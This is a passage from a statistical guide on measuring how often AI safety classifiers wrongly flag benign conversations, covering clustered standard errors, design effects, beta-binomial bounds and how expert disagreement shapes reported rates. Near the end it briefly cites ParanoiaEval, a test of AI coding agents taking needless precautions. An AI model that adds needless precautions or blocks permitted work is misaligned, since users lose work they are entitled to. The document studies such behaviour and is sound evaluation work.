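With ρ = 0.05 and a target of 3,000 effective cases, 300 users need to supply 19 conversations each, or 5,700 in all. If the evaluator has only 160 users, each needs to supply 285, or 45,600 in all. With 150 users, no number of conversations is enough, because the effective number of cases always stays below 150/0.05 = 3,000.

The ceiling is much lower for repeated answers to one prompt, where ρ is usually high. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, the ten ratings of an item counted for as much as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and the instructions. Even for the least repetitive model, adding more ratings could not raise that number above 1.99.

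### Clusters of unequal size

Real clusters differ in size, and a few very active users can dominate a log. Let cluster c contain m_c cases. The derivation above still works cluster by cluster, provided that ρ is the same everywhere and that large clusters have the same flag rate as small ones. Adding up the variances gives a design effect of

1 + (Σ m_c² / n − 1) · ρ

The quantity Σ m_c²/n is the size of the cluster to which a randomly chosen case belongs, on average. It is larger than the ordinary average m̄, because large clusters contain more of the cases. If CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean, then

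Σ m_c² / n = m̄(1 + CV²)

If users have a mean of 10 conversations each, with a CV of 2 and ρ = 0.05, a randomly chosen conversation belongs to a user with 50 conversations on average, and the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Using the plain mean of 10 would give 1.45 and overstate the effective sample size by a factor of almost 2.4.

Anglin regards the plain mean as a reasonable approximation, and it is when group sizes vary little. In one of Anglin's simulated designs, the number of texts per person has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, so the correction raises 30 only to 30.8. Group sizes vary far more in chat logs. One of Kireyev's GPT-4o sets has 14,966 conversations from 10,399 addresses, an average of 1.4 per address. But 34% of the conversations come from addresses with more than one, so roughly 500 addresses supplied about ten each. Even if those 500 all supplied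 the same number, a randomly chosen conversation would come from an address with about four on average. Since ρ multiplies the size minus one, the plain average would understate the extra variance by a factor of about seven.

The assumption that group size and flag rate are unrelated can also fail. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examined 946 documents of 3 to 197 sentences. The average document has 14.8 sentences, but a randomly chosen sentence comes from a document with 26.4 sentences on average. Longer documents had a slightly higher share of sentences with scores below a cutoff, so the paper calls the assumption doubtful at two of its cutoffs. In safety data, a biologist who uses a chatbot all day may well have more conversations and a higher rate of false flags than a casual user. In that case the formula understates the variance.

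### Computing the standard error from the clusters themselves

An evaluator who already has the data doesn't need a formula with a single ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences into the evaluation of language models. The method starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds the products of deviations for every pair of cases in the same cluster. If s_ic is the score of case i in cluster c and s̄ is the mean score,

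SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

When cases in a cluster tend to deviate from the mean in the same direction, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For flags coded as 0 or 1, the whole expression reduces to a comparison between the number of flags x_c in each cluster and the number expected at the average rate:

SE = (1/n) · √(Σ_c (x_c − m_c · p̂)²)

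Suppose 100 users supply ten conversations each, and the classifier wrongly flags ten of the 1,000. The estimated rate is 1% and each user's expected count is 0.1. The formula for independent cases gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. If the ten flags fall on ten different users, the clustered formula gives almost the same figure, 0.30. If two users receive five flags each, their counts are each 4.9 above expectation, and the other 98 users are each 0.1 below it. The sum of squares is 2 × 4.9² + 98 × 0.1² = 49, so the standard error is 7/1,000, or 0.70 points. The design effect is about 5, and the 1,000 conversations are worth about 200. (With all the flags on two users, the 0.70 is itself a rough figure.)

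When an evaluator groups messages by user, the formula also covers dependence within a conversation, because it includes every pair of messages from the same user. It doesn't cover dependence between different users' messages that share a template.

Miller applied the method to results from Anthropic models on three public tests. A newer measurement comes from Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, a study of whether chatbots recommend particular estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers by name. Żatuchin put 120 prompts to four models five times each. Squaring Miller's ratios of clustered to ordinary standard errors gives design effects that can stand beside Żatuchin's:

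| Data | Cases | Clusters | Design effect | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.2 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (translated mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 3.5 | about 710 |
| Żatuchin's responses | 2,400 | 120 prompts | 5.9 | 407 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much information. In Żatuchin's data ρ is 0.258, so 120 prompts can't provide more information than 120/0.258, or 465, independent answers, however many times each prompt is repeated. Żatuchin's 20 answers per prompt already come close to that limit, so more answers would add little.

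Correcting for clustering can change a study's conclusion. On nine pairs of translated prompts, the models named a person in 66 of 180 answers in English and in 28 of 180 in the local language. If all 360 answers were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in 137,000 studies. After the correction, it would arise about once in 14, so Żatuchin treats the question as open. The design effect also varied between countries, from 2.3 for 600 Polish answers to 8.9 for 780 from the Baltic states. The larger Baltic sample therefore has an effective size of about 88, compared with 260 for Poland.

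### A published rate with an unclear unit

Kaur uses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 to show what a reader loses when a developer leaves the unit unclear. The card described a test with 328 prompts. On four of them, the model gave a response that was scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses, while the published count of four referred to prompts. The rate per response matters to users, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, there could have been from 4 to 20 of them, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The card mentions that about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, and Kaur points out that this describes intraclass correlation in words.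 Dividing four by 1,640 would give the lowest possible rate and a misleadingly narrow interval.

The test concerned harmful answers, but a developer could make the same mistake with false interventions by counting flagged users in the numerator and conversations in the denominator. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents gave the correlation within clusters, ρ. Kaur asks developers to publish the unit, the number of responses per prompt, and ρ or an upper bound on it, all of which they could calculate from data they already have.

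### When clustering does not matter

If each cluster contributes a single case, m is 1 and the design effect is 1, whatever the value of ρ. The design effect depends on the number of cases per cluster in the sample, not in the whole log. Suppose a service has a million users with ten conversations each, and the evaluator draws 3,000 conversations at random. Only about four pairs of conversations will come from the same user, so the evaluator can ignore clustering by user. Drawing 300 users and taking all of their conversations would also give 3,000 cases, but with ρ = 0.05 they would provide only as much information as 2,069 independent cases.

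Picking one conversation from each user also avoids clusters, but it gives every user equal weight, so the result is an average over users. If heavy users have a higher rate of false flags, this average is lower than the rate per conversation.

Whether clustering matters also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Anglin asks whether the classifier will ever be used on people outside the sample. Suppose a company runs a classifier for exactly 40 client firms and samples conversations at random from all 40. For a claim about those 40, the differences between firms add no sampling error, because every firm is in the sample. If the company wants to predict the rate for new clients, it has only 40 clusters, and the ceiling applies again. Abadie and colleagues, the economists Miller cites on clustered standard errors, likewise say that the need to adjust for clustering depends on how the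 clusters entered the sample.

Grouping matters less when two versions of a classifier are compared on the same conversations, because a user whose topics raise both rates equally doesn't change the difference between them. Żatuchin therefore compared the four models within each prompt and did not apply the design effect, which would have corrected in the wrong direction. Differences from the same user can still be related, for instance if a new version stops flagging chemistry and one chemist wrote many of the sampled conversations. Miller deals with this by applying the clustered formula to the differences between scores.

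### How many cases to take from each cluster

If new users cost nothing extra, the best plan is to take one conversation from each. Often they do cost extra, for example when the evaluator recruits and pays testers, or when an author has to write each new template by hand. Let c₁ be the cost of adding a cluster and c₂ the cost of each case within it. An effective sample of n₀ needs b = n₀[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] clusters, and each costs c₁ + c₂m, so the total cost is

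n₀ · [c₁ρ + c₂(1 − ρ) + c₂ρm + c₁(1 − ρ)/m]

Only the last two terms depend on m. Their product doesn't, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting c₂ρm equal to c₁(1 − ρ)/m gives the best cluster size:

m = √( (c₁/c₂) · (1 − ρ)/ρ )

Suppose recruiting a tester costs 20 times as much as one conversation, and ρ is 0.05. The formula gives √(20 × 19), or about 19.5. The next table shows the cost of 3,000 effective cases, with the price of one conversation as the unit:

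| Conversations per tester | Testers | Conversations | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 63,000 |
| 10 | 435 | 4,350 | 13,050 |
| 19 | 300 | 5,700 | 11,700 |
| 40 | 222 | 8,880 | 13,320 |
| 100 | 179 | 17,900 | 21,480 |

Halving or doubling the best number of conversations per tester raises the cost by less than 15%. A wrong guess about ρ is more serious. If ρ turns out to be 0.2, the 5,700 conversations from 300 testers are worth 1,239 independent ones instead of 3,000, and the best number would have been about nine per tester. For repeated answers to the same prompt, with ρ around 0.9, the formula gives 1.5 answers per prompt even when a new prompt costs 20 times as much as another answer. An evaluator should then write more prompts and sample each only once or twice.

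## How strong is the grouping when flags are rare, and which interval still holds?

Every formula for clustered cases needs a value of ρ. The sampling error of a false-intervention rate depends on whether cases from the same user tend to fall on the same side of the classifier's threshold. The correlation of the classifier's scores can be a poor guide to that, although it is easier to estimate because every case has a score and perhaps one in a thousand has a flag.

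### Correlated flags and correlated scores

With p for the flag rate among benign cases, the ρ in the design effect equals

ρ = (P(both flagged) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The numerator is the difference between how often the classifier flags both cases and how often it would do so if they were independent.

*The Exceedance Design Effect*, a 2026 preprint by Adam Noonan, an independent researcher, gives an artificial example in which the two correlations differ widely. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each cluster contains two cases. In half of the clusters, the two scores are identical. In the other half, they add up to 1, so 0.95 is paired with 0.05. The two kinds of pair cancel out, so the score correlation is zero.

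Suppose half the pairs are identical and half are opposite, so the score correlation is zero, and the classifier flags the top 10% of scores. It flags both cases in 10% of the identical pairs and in none of the opposite pairs, which is 5% of all pairs. If the cases were independent, it would flag both in 1% of pairs. The flag correlation is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.44, and the variance is 44% higher than the score correlation implies. If only 30% of the pairs are identical, the score correlation is −0.40 but the flag correlation is still 0.22. An evaluator who used the scores would conclude that clustering had made the estimate more precise, when it had made it less precise.

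Noonan found a similar gap in real data. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying paragraph, and Noonan used a model's score for "no answer" on 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs. Within paragraphs, the correlation of the scores was −0.003. When Noonan treated the top 10% of scores as flags, the correlation of the flags was 0.064. Randomly reshuffling the questions among the paragraphs gave a value above 0.007 only 5% of the time, so 0.064 is unlikely to be chance. With about ten questions per paragraph, it would give a design effect of roughly 1.6, while the scores suggest no correction at all. (Noonan does not claim an effective sample size here, because paragraphs from the same article may also be related.)

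None of this changes the design-effect formula for a fixed threshold, and Noonan doesn't claim a new one. The preprint's theorem covers thresholds that a developer sets from a sample, for example at the score that 99.9% of benign cases fall below. A different sample would have given a different threshold, so the true flag rate varies around its target. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) describe this variation for independent cases in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*. If a developer aims to leave 10% of cases above the threshold and sets it from only 30 cases, the probability that more than 15% will lie above it is about 0.15.

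Noonan proves that in large samples clustering multiplies the variance of this share by the same design effect, with ρ again the correlation of the flags. A developer who uses 10,000 independent benign cases to set a threshold that flags 0.1% of them should expect the true rate to differ from 0.1% by typically about 0.03 percentage points. With clusters of ten and ρ = 0.1, the difference is about 0.04 points. This second figure is approximate because the theorem holds for a fixed target as the number of clusters grows and gives no error bound for targets close to zero.

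### How ρ changes with the threshold

The flag correlation also depends on where the threshold is. Noonan took 14,041 sentences from the document corpus described earlier and scored them with a model that finds names in text. Noonan then drew about 1,000 sentences at a time, as whole documents, set a cutoff from each draw, and measured how much the share of all sentences below that cutoff varied over 4,000 draws. The same procedure at four cutoffs gave four effective sample sizes:

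| Share of sentences above the cutoff | Flag correlation | Effective size of about 1,000 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.135 | 217 |
| 20% | 0.083 | 326 |
| 10% | 0.037 | 485 |
| 5% | 0.027 | 621 |

A dataset therefore has no single effective sample size, and a larger effective sample size does not necessarily make the rate easier to measure. The relative half-width is about 34% for a 5% rate with 621 effective cases, but about 13% for a 50% rate with only 217.

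ρ should fall as flags become rarer if each score is the sum of a part shared by all of a user's cases and a part specific to each case. A very high score usually requires both parts to be high. The user's next case has the same shared part, but its specific part will probably be ordinary, leaving the score below the threshold. For normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.6, Noonan gives flag correlations of 0.32 when the classifier flags 10% of cases, 0.27 at 5% and 0.18 at 1%. Extending the calculation to 0.1% gives about 0.09. With ten cases per user, the design effect falls from 3.9 at a 10% flag rate to about 1.8 at 0.1%, whereas using the score correlation would give 6.4 at every flag rate.

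Blood measurements from a US health survey show the same tendency. For all five substances Noonan tabulates, the correlation within groups of participants is lower at the 99th percentile than at the 90th. For sodium, it falls from 0.113 to 0.036. But the normal model's predictions of the individual correlations ranged from 0.39 to 7 times the measured value, so it cannot reliably convert a score correlation into a flag correlation.

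ρ does not always fall as flags become rarer. When p is tiny, ρ is almost equal to the probability that the classifier flags a case given that it has flagged another from the same cluster. As the threshold rises, this probability approaches a limit called the tail-dependence coefficient. For jointly normal scores with a correlation below 1, the coefficient is zero. In the artificial example of identical and opposite pairs, it is 0.5, and ρ rises from 0.44 at a flag rate of 10% to almost 0.50 at 0.1%. If two cases are exact copies with probability q and otherwise independent, ρ equals q at every threshold.

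In data full of pasted prompts and filled-in templates, an evaluator therefore has no reason to expect ρ to be small just because flags are rare. Noonan's measurements go no further than the 99th percentile, where the flag rate is 1%, ten times as high as 0.1%.

### Why a handful of flags cannot settle ρ

Since ρ is nearly the probability that a flagged user's next conversation is also flagged, estimating it requires users with flags. Suppose 300 users supply ten conversations each and the classifier wrongly flags three of the 3,000. Each flagged conversation can be compared with nine others from the same user, which gives 27 comparisons. If the flags fall on three different users, none of the comparisons includes a second flag and the estimate of ρ is about zero. If two fall on one user, the estimate is 2/27, or 0.07. If all three do, the estimate is 6/27, or 0.22. The estimated design effect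 is then about 1, 1.7 or 3, depending on how the three flags are spread across users.

Even when the correlation is substantial, the most likely result is that no user has more than one flag. Under the beta-binomial model described below, about 55% of such samples give this result when the flag rate is 0.1% and ρ = 0.1. An evaluator who ignored clustering whenever no user had more than one flag would therefore be wrong in more than half of these samples.

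Even hundreds of flags can leave the strength of the grouping uncertain. In Noonan's corpus, about 700 sentences lie above the 95th percentile, but two reasonable estimators gave correlations of 0.027 and 0.050. The estimators weight documents differently, and the correlation seems to vary between documents. The lower estimate predicted an effective size of 575 and the higher one predicted 428, while the measured size was 621.

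The evaluator should therefore plan for a range of ρ rather than a single estimate. The range can start from the flag correlation at a lower threshold, where there are more flags, but should extend higher if the data contain copies. For clusters of ten, the earlier plan to measure a rate of 0.1% to within half its value requires about 22,300 cases at ρ = 0.05, 29,200 at 0.1 and 56,800 at 0.3. If that range is too wide to budget for, the evaluator can take fewer cases from each user. With two per user, the plan requires about 16,100, 16,900 and 20,000 cases at the same values of ρ. This weaker dependence on the unknown ρ may alone justify the extra cost of recruiting users.

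### Intervals that allow for clusters

After collecting the data, the evaluator needs an interval that is wide enough. One simple method is to put the effective sample size into the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula in place of n. Anglin adds a correction for having few clusters. With b clusters, the corrected size is

n* = n_eff · (z/t)²

where t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution with b − 1 degrees of freedom. This quantile is larger than z = 1.96 because a variance estimated from a few clusters is itself uncertain. With five users the correction halves the effective sample size, with 20 it removes about 12%, and with 300 less than 1%.

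For 15 flags in 15,351 cases, the Agresti–Coull interval for independent data ran from 0.058% to 0.163%. If those cases came from about 1,535 users with ten each, and the correlation within users (ρ) was 0.1, the interval would run from 0.045% to 0.197%.

The bootstrap imitates repeated sampling instead of using a formula. It draws a new sample from the data with replacement, calculates the rate, repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A cluster bootstrap draws users and keeps all their cases. A hierarchical bootstrap draws users and then redraws cases within each one, which adds variation and usually widens the interval. Anglin also proposes a "regularized" version of each, which adds an invented user with one success and one failure before resampling, much as the Agresti–Coull interval adds invented cases.

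Anglin compared these methods in a simulated population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier was right 90% of the time on average, and its accuracy varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes ρ about 0.1. Anglin drew 1,000 samples of each size, ranging from 5 to 50 people with an average of either 3 or 30 texts each, and counted how many of the 95% intervals contained the true value. The analytic methods had to estimate ρ from each sample.

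| Method | Coverage, about 3 texts each (5 to 50 people) | Coverage, about 30 texts each (20 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agresti–Coull on n_eff | about 95% | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull on n* | about 95% | 94.7% |
| Regularized cluster bootstrap | about 95% | 91.7% |
| Regularized hierarchical bootstrap | slightly above 95% | 94.7% |

Methods that ignored the clusters did worse. With 30 texts per person, the ordinary Agresti–Coull interval contained the true value only about 65% of the time. With three texts per person, an ordinary bootstrap reached about 92% coverage, even with the invented cases. The Wald interval contained the true value too rarely even after correction for clustering. Without the invented person, the cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage with 30 texts per person, and it stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

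Anglin recommends the regularized cluster bootstrap for about three texts per person, because it gives narrower intervals than the hierarchical version. For larger clusters, Anglin recommends the Wilson or Agresti–Coull interval on n* for simple proportions, and the regularized hierarchical bootstrap for other measures.

The simulation did not test rates near 0.1%. At 90% accuracy, which is a 10% error rate, about 73% of people in Anglin's population would have at least one error among 30 texts. At a rate of 0.1%, with ρ = 0.1 and ten cases per person, only 0.7% of people would have a flag. Anglin's largest samples contained about 150 errors, and an evaluator would need 150,000 cases to see as many flags at 0.1%. The ranking of methods may carry over to samples of that size, but the coverage figures can't be relied on for a sample with five or ten flags.

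A third method estimates the variance directly from the clusters. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) derive a cluster-robust variance for any smooth measure computed from the counts of right and wrong classifications. For a false-intervention rate, it reduces to the clustered standard error given earlier, computed on benign cases only. When clusters overlap, for example because different users share prompt templates, Hong and colleagues point to an extension called multi-way clustering.

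Their simulations include a classifier with a false-positive rate of 10%, tested on clusters of 100 to 300 observations with strong dependence. The cluster-robust interval contained the true rate in 93.3% of samples with 50 clusters and in 94.3% with 200. An interval that ignored the clusters contained it in about 26%. With only 25 clusters, coverage for some other measures fell to about 85%. When only 1% of cases belonged to a class, normal approximations also became unreliable for measures that depend on that class. Those rare cases were true positives, but a similar problem is likely when flags are rare.

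The clustered formula produces a Wald interval with a better standard error, so the interval still has the Wald method's faults at low rates. If the formula gives a design effect of 1.9 for the 15 flags in 15,351 cases, the interval runs from 0.030% to 0.166%. The Agresti–Coull interval with the same design effect has an upper limit of 0.197%, and is the better choice for an evaluator worried about too many interventions.

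Hong and colleagues also give a sample-size formula. To show that a rate lies below a limit p₀ when its true value is p₁, with a 5% risk of passing a classifier at the limit and an 80% chance of passing the good one, the number of cases is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · V / (p₀ − p₁)²

where V is the variance per case, normally taken from a pilot study. For a flag rate, V is p₁(1 − p₁) times the design effect. In their simulations of the F1 score, a summary of precision and recall, sample sizes from this method gave close to the intended power.

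The formula works less well for rare flags. With a limit of 0.1% and a true rate of 0.05%, it gives 12,359 independent cases, while the binomial calculation gave about 19,440. With only 12,359 cases, the normal test would pass a classifier at the limit about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and one at half the limit about 72% of the time instead of 80%. A design effect of 1.9 raises the formula's answer to about 23,500, which is probably too low for the same reason. If a small pilot contains no flags, the estimate of V is zero, so the formula gives a required sample of zero.

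The beta-binomial model is better suited to very low rates because it describes the counts themselves. It gives each user a personal flag probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p, and treats the user's cases as independent once that probability is fixed. The parameters of the beta distribution are

α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

When p is 0.1% and ρ is 0.1, most users have a probability of being flagged very close to zero, and a few have a much higher one. This is plausible for a classifier that rarely flags anyone except chemists. But the evaluator has to assume the shape of the distribution, because a few flags are not enough to test it.

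### No flags in a clustered sample

When a sample contains no flags, the methods that estimate the variance from the data fail. The cluster-robust variance is zero, and every bootstrap sample has a rate of zero, so both intervals shrink to a point. Hong and colleagues exclude rates of exactly 0% or 100% from their theory. Anglin's invented person prevents this collapse in the cluster bootstrap, but the upper end of the interval then comes almost entirely from that person's single flag. That upper end is about 3/n, the bound for independent cases, however correlated the real cases are.

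The beta-binomial model still gives an answer if the evaluator supplies ρ from outside. The chance that a user with m conversations has no flag is

P(no flag) = β/(α + β) · (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) · … · (β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)

With a limit of 0.1%, ten conversations per user and ρ = 0.1, α is 0.009, β is 8.991, and the product is 0.99303. A classifier at the limit has no more than a 5% chance of a clean run over b users when 0.99303^b ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 429 users, or 4,290 conversations. If cases were independent, 2,995 would be enough. Multiplying 2,995 by the design effect of 1.9 gives 5,691, about a third more than the model requires.

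The two clustered figures differ because the chance of a clean run depends on how many users have any flags, while the variance also depends on how the flags are spread among those users. Among 1,000 users with 10,000 conversations, a classifier at the limit would produce ten flags on average, and about seven users would have at least one, or 1.43 flags per flagged user. A run is clean if the sample includes none of the flagged users, so the sample must be about 1.43 times as large as for independent cases. The design effect of 1.9 is roughly the average number of flags on the user behind a randomly chosen flag, which is higher than 1.43 because users with several flags contribute more of the flags.

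The same calculation for other values of ρ, still with whole users of ten conversations, shows how much depends on the assumption:

| ρ | Cases under the beta-binomial model | 2,995 times the design effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.05 | 3,650 | 4,343 |
| 0.1 | 4,290 | 5,691 |
| 0.3 | 6,930 | 11,082 |
| 0.5 | 10,230 | 16,473 |
| 1 | 29,950 | 29,950 |

Kaur advises against putting n_eff into the exact interval. That interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, while n_eff is usually a fraction and matches only the variance, so the substitution loses the coverage guarantee that is the exact interval's advantage. Kaur would report the exact interval for the actual counts alongside one that models the dependence, using either the beta-binomial or generalized estimating equations, a regression method for clustered data. Kaur's advice doesn't contradict Anglin,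 whose Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals are already approximations based on the variance.

For 4,290 conversations without a flag, the exact one-sided bound for independent cases is 0.070%, which is too low if ρ is 0.1. The beta-binomial bound is 0.1%. The exact formula with n_eff = 2,258 gives 0.133%, which is conservative.

The model's figure is not guaranteed either, because users could have the same ρ with a different pattern of flags. If most flagged users have one flag and a very few have all ten conversations flagged, about 3,300 cases are enough. If flags nearly always come in pairs, about 5,500 are needed. No pattern with ρ = 0.1 and ten conversations per user requires more than about 5,500 cases, so an evaluator who trusts the value of ρ but not the beta distribution can multiply by the design effect and collect the extra cases.

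## How many cases remain usable after experts have checked them?

Every sample size so far counts benign cases, but a conversation in a log comes without a label. Someone qualified has to read it and decide whether it is harmless, and the sample shrinks at each step:

usable n = cases collected × share that experts have time to label × share that they judge benign × share on which they agree

Each share applies to the cases left after the previous step. Suppose an evaluator collects 20,000 conversations to show that the rate is below 0.1% with the zero-flag plan, which requires 2,995 usable cases. Experts have time to label 15% of the conversations, or 3,000. If they judge 95% of these benign and agree on 90% of those, 2,565 remain. Even if the classifier flags none of them, the evaluator can only show that the rate is below 0.117%. The experts would need to label 3,503 conversations to leave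 2,995 usable cases.

Expert time is often the tightest limit. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) drew 20,000 sessions at random from users of a mental-health chatbot who had agreed to share their data. A language model judge checked every session four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the sessions that the judge had flagged but the chatbot's own safety classifier had not. In the first 10,000 sessions, one flag in four runs was enough to require review, which gave the clinicians 276 sessions to read. They could not sustain that workload, so the researchers required three flags out of four for the second 10,000, which left 68 to review.

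Flagged sessions alone aren't enough to calculate a false-intervention rate, but clinicians also read a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 sessions (3%), without seeing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found risk in six. The judge had wrongly flagged five of the other 594. If a referral for review counts as the intervention, the judge's false-intervention rate is 0.8%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.3% to 1.9%. In this design, the remaining 19,400 sessions don't narrow that interval.

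The audit's best-known bound is on missed risk, and Stamatis and colleagues give no such bound for false interventions. The system missed no risk in the 600 sessions, so they conclude from the rule of three that it misses risk in at most 0.50% of all sessions. But only six of the 600 sessions contained any risk, so the system could still be missing up to 39% of the risky ones.

### What a second reader costs and shows

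Having a second expert read each conversation doubles the number of labels without adding a case. If the evaluator can pay for 3,503 labels and uses two per conversation, the experts can check only 1,751 conversations. About 1,497 of these will be usable. If the classifier wrongly intervenes in none of them, the upper bound on its rate of wrong intervention is 0.2%.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) validated VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians shared 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians reading each one and rating the chatbot's behaviour on five questions. The 270 readings produced 1,350 ratings, but the sample is still 90 conversations.

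In return, the extra readers show how often experts disagree. The 90 conversations gave 450 items to rate, and all three clinicians agreed on 336 of them. They split two to one on 113 and three ways on one, for which the researchers used the psychologist's rating. Keeping only the unanimous items would discard a quarter of the data. In 63 of the 229 pairs of conflicting ratings, one clinician saw best practice where the other saw a high potential for harm.

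Bentley and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance matters when nearly every case is benign, because two readers who each label a random 1% of cases harmful will agree on 98% of all cases. In the mental-health audit, clinicians agreed on 332 of 343 sessions, or 97%. The judge had flagged these sessions, and about 23% of them contained risk, so chance alone would give about 64% agreement. Corrected for chance, the agreement is roughly 0.9.

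Neither figure is strong evidence of how often chemists or security experts would agree that a request is harmless. The VERA-MH clinicians also all worked for one company and trained together, which Bentley and colleagues say may have inflated their agreement. The study's language-model judge reached an alpha of 0.81 against the clinicians' majority rating. That doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a clinician, because a majority rating varies less than a single rater's. When the judge was treated as an additional rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

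### What dropping disputed cases does to the rate

Many evaluators drop the cases on which experts disagree. This shrinks the sample somewhat and also changes what the evaluator measures, because the classifier and the experts tend to have trouble with the same cases.

Suppose 90% of benign cases are clear and the classifier flags 0.05% of them. The other 10% are disputed, and it flags 1% of those. Out of 100,000 benign cases, it wrongly flags 45 clear ones and 100 disputed ones, so the overall rate is 0.145%. If the evaluator drops the disputed cases, the evaluator also drops 69% of the wrong flags, and the measured rate falls to 0.05% (45 of 90,000).

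A larger sample makes this worse. With a limit of 0.1%, the earlier plan of about 19,440 cases and up to twelve flags passes a classifier with a true rate of 0.05% in 82% of runs. If the sample contains only clear cases, the plan will pass this classifier just as often, because its rate on clear cases is 0.05%, although its true rate across all cases is 45% above the limit. If the sample included the disputed cases, the classifier would almost never pass.

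*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) compares clear and disputed cases in videos of gallbladder surgery. The surgeon has to expose certain structures before clipping anything, and software can check the video to confirm that they are exposed. Three experts from a pool of twenty rated each video, and their majority decided whether the exposure was sufficient. A false positive here means that the software confirmed a video in which the exposure was insufficient. The software's threshold was set to keep such errors at 10% on average.

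| Insufficient test videos | Number | Falsely confirmed | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear (no expert judged them sufficient) | 199 | 17 | 8.5% |
| Disputed (one of three did) | 39 | 8 | 20.5% |
| All | 238 | 25 | 10.5% |

Without the disputed videos, the study would have reported an error rate of 8.5% instead of 10.5%. The software was 2.4 times as likely to err on a disputed video as on a clear one, far less than the factor of 20 in the invented example. The true ratio could be quite different, because there were only 39 disputed videos and the confidence interval for their error rate runs from 9.3% to 36.5%.

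Xiang and colleagues also prove that the problem can grow as software improves. Software that has learned what experts look for gives a higher score to a video that some experts would accept than to one that all would reject. If the threshold is set to keep the overall error rate fixed, more of the errors then fall on disputed videos. In their training data, 27% of insufficient videos were disputed. With the overall error rate held at 10%, cutting the rate on clear videos from 6% to 3% raises the rate on disputed ones from 21% to 29%. An evaluator who looked only at clear videos would report that the error rate had halved, even though the overall rate had not changed.

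The proof assumes an idealised panel and software versions that differ only in how much noise they add to expert opinion. The evidence from real software is weaker. Across eleven versions, accuracy and errors on disputed videos had a rank correlation of 0.89, but the 95% interval was −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, the less accurate of two versions made more errors on disputed cases, the opposite of the predicted trend.

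### Ways to treat disputed cases

To compare the alternatives on the same cases, suppose three experts read each of 100,000 benign cases, and every disputed case gets two votes for "benign" and one for "harmful".

| Treatment | Readings per case | Cases kept | Reported rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two readers, drop if they disagree | 2 | 93,333 | 0.084% |
| Three readers, drop unless all agree | 3 | 90,000 | 0.05% |
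| Majority of three | 3 | 100,000 | 0.145% |
| Two readers, a third if they disagree | 2.07 | 100,000 | 0.145% |
| Weight each case by its share of benign votes | 3 | 96,667 (sum of weights) | 0.116% |
| Report disputed cases as their own group | 3 | 90,000 and 10,000 | 0.05% and 1% |

The first two rows differ because two readers miss one-third of the disputes, those where both happen to vote "benign". Adding a reader under a unanimity rule therefore lowers the reported rate, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

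In one form of adjudication, a third reader labels only the cases on which the first two disagree. This gives the same labels as a majority vote of three readers, provided the third judges independently, and needs about 30% fewer readings. The mental-health audit used this method, and a third psychologist had to decide only 11 of its 343 double-read sessions. However, when the first two readers agree on a case, nobody learns whether a third would have disagreed.

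Both methods turn a split vote into a firm label. If the disputed cases had one benign vote each instead of two, the majority would call them all harmful and the reported rate would fall from 0.145% to 0.05%. Weighting each case by its votes avoids this abrupt change. A case with two benign votes out of three counts as two-thirds of a benign case, and a flag on it counts as two-thirds of a wrong flag. The result estimates how often the classifier flags a case that a randomly chosen expert would call benign.

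In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a test of needless precautions by AI coding agents, two experts judged each example separately and then discussed every disagreement. They discarded 504 examples and kept 5,574. The 504 include examples they agreed to reject and examples they never agreed on, so we can't tell from that number how many were disputed.

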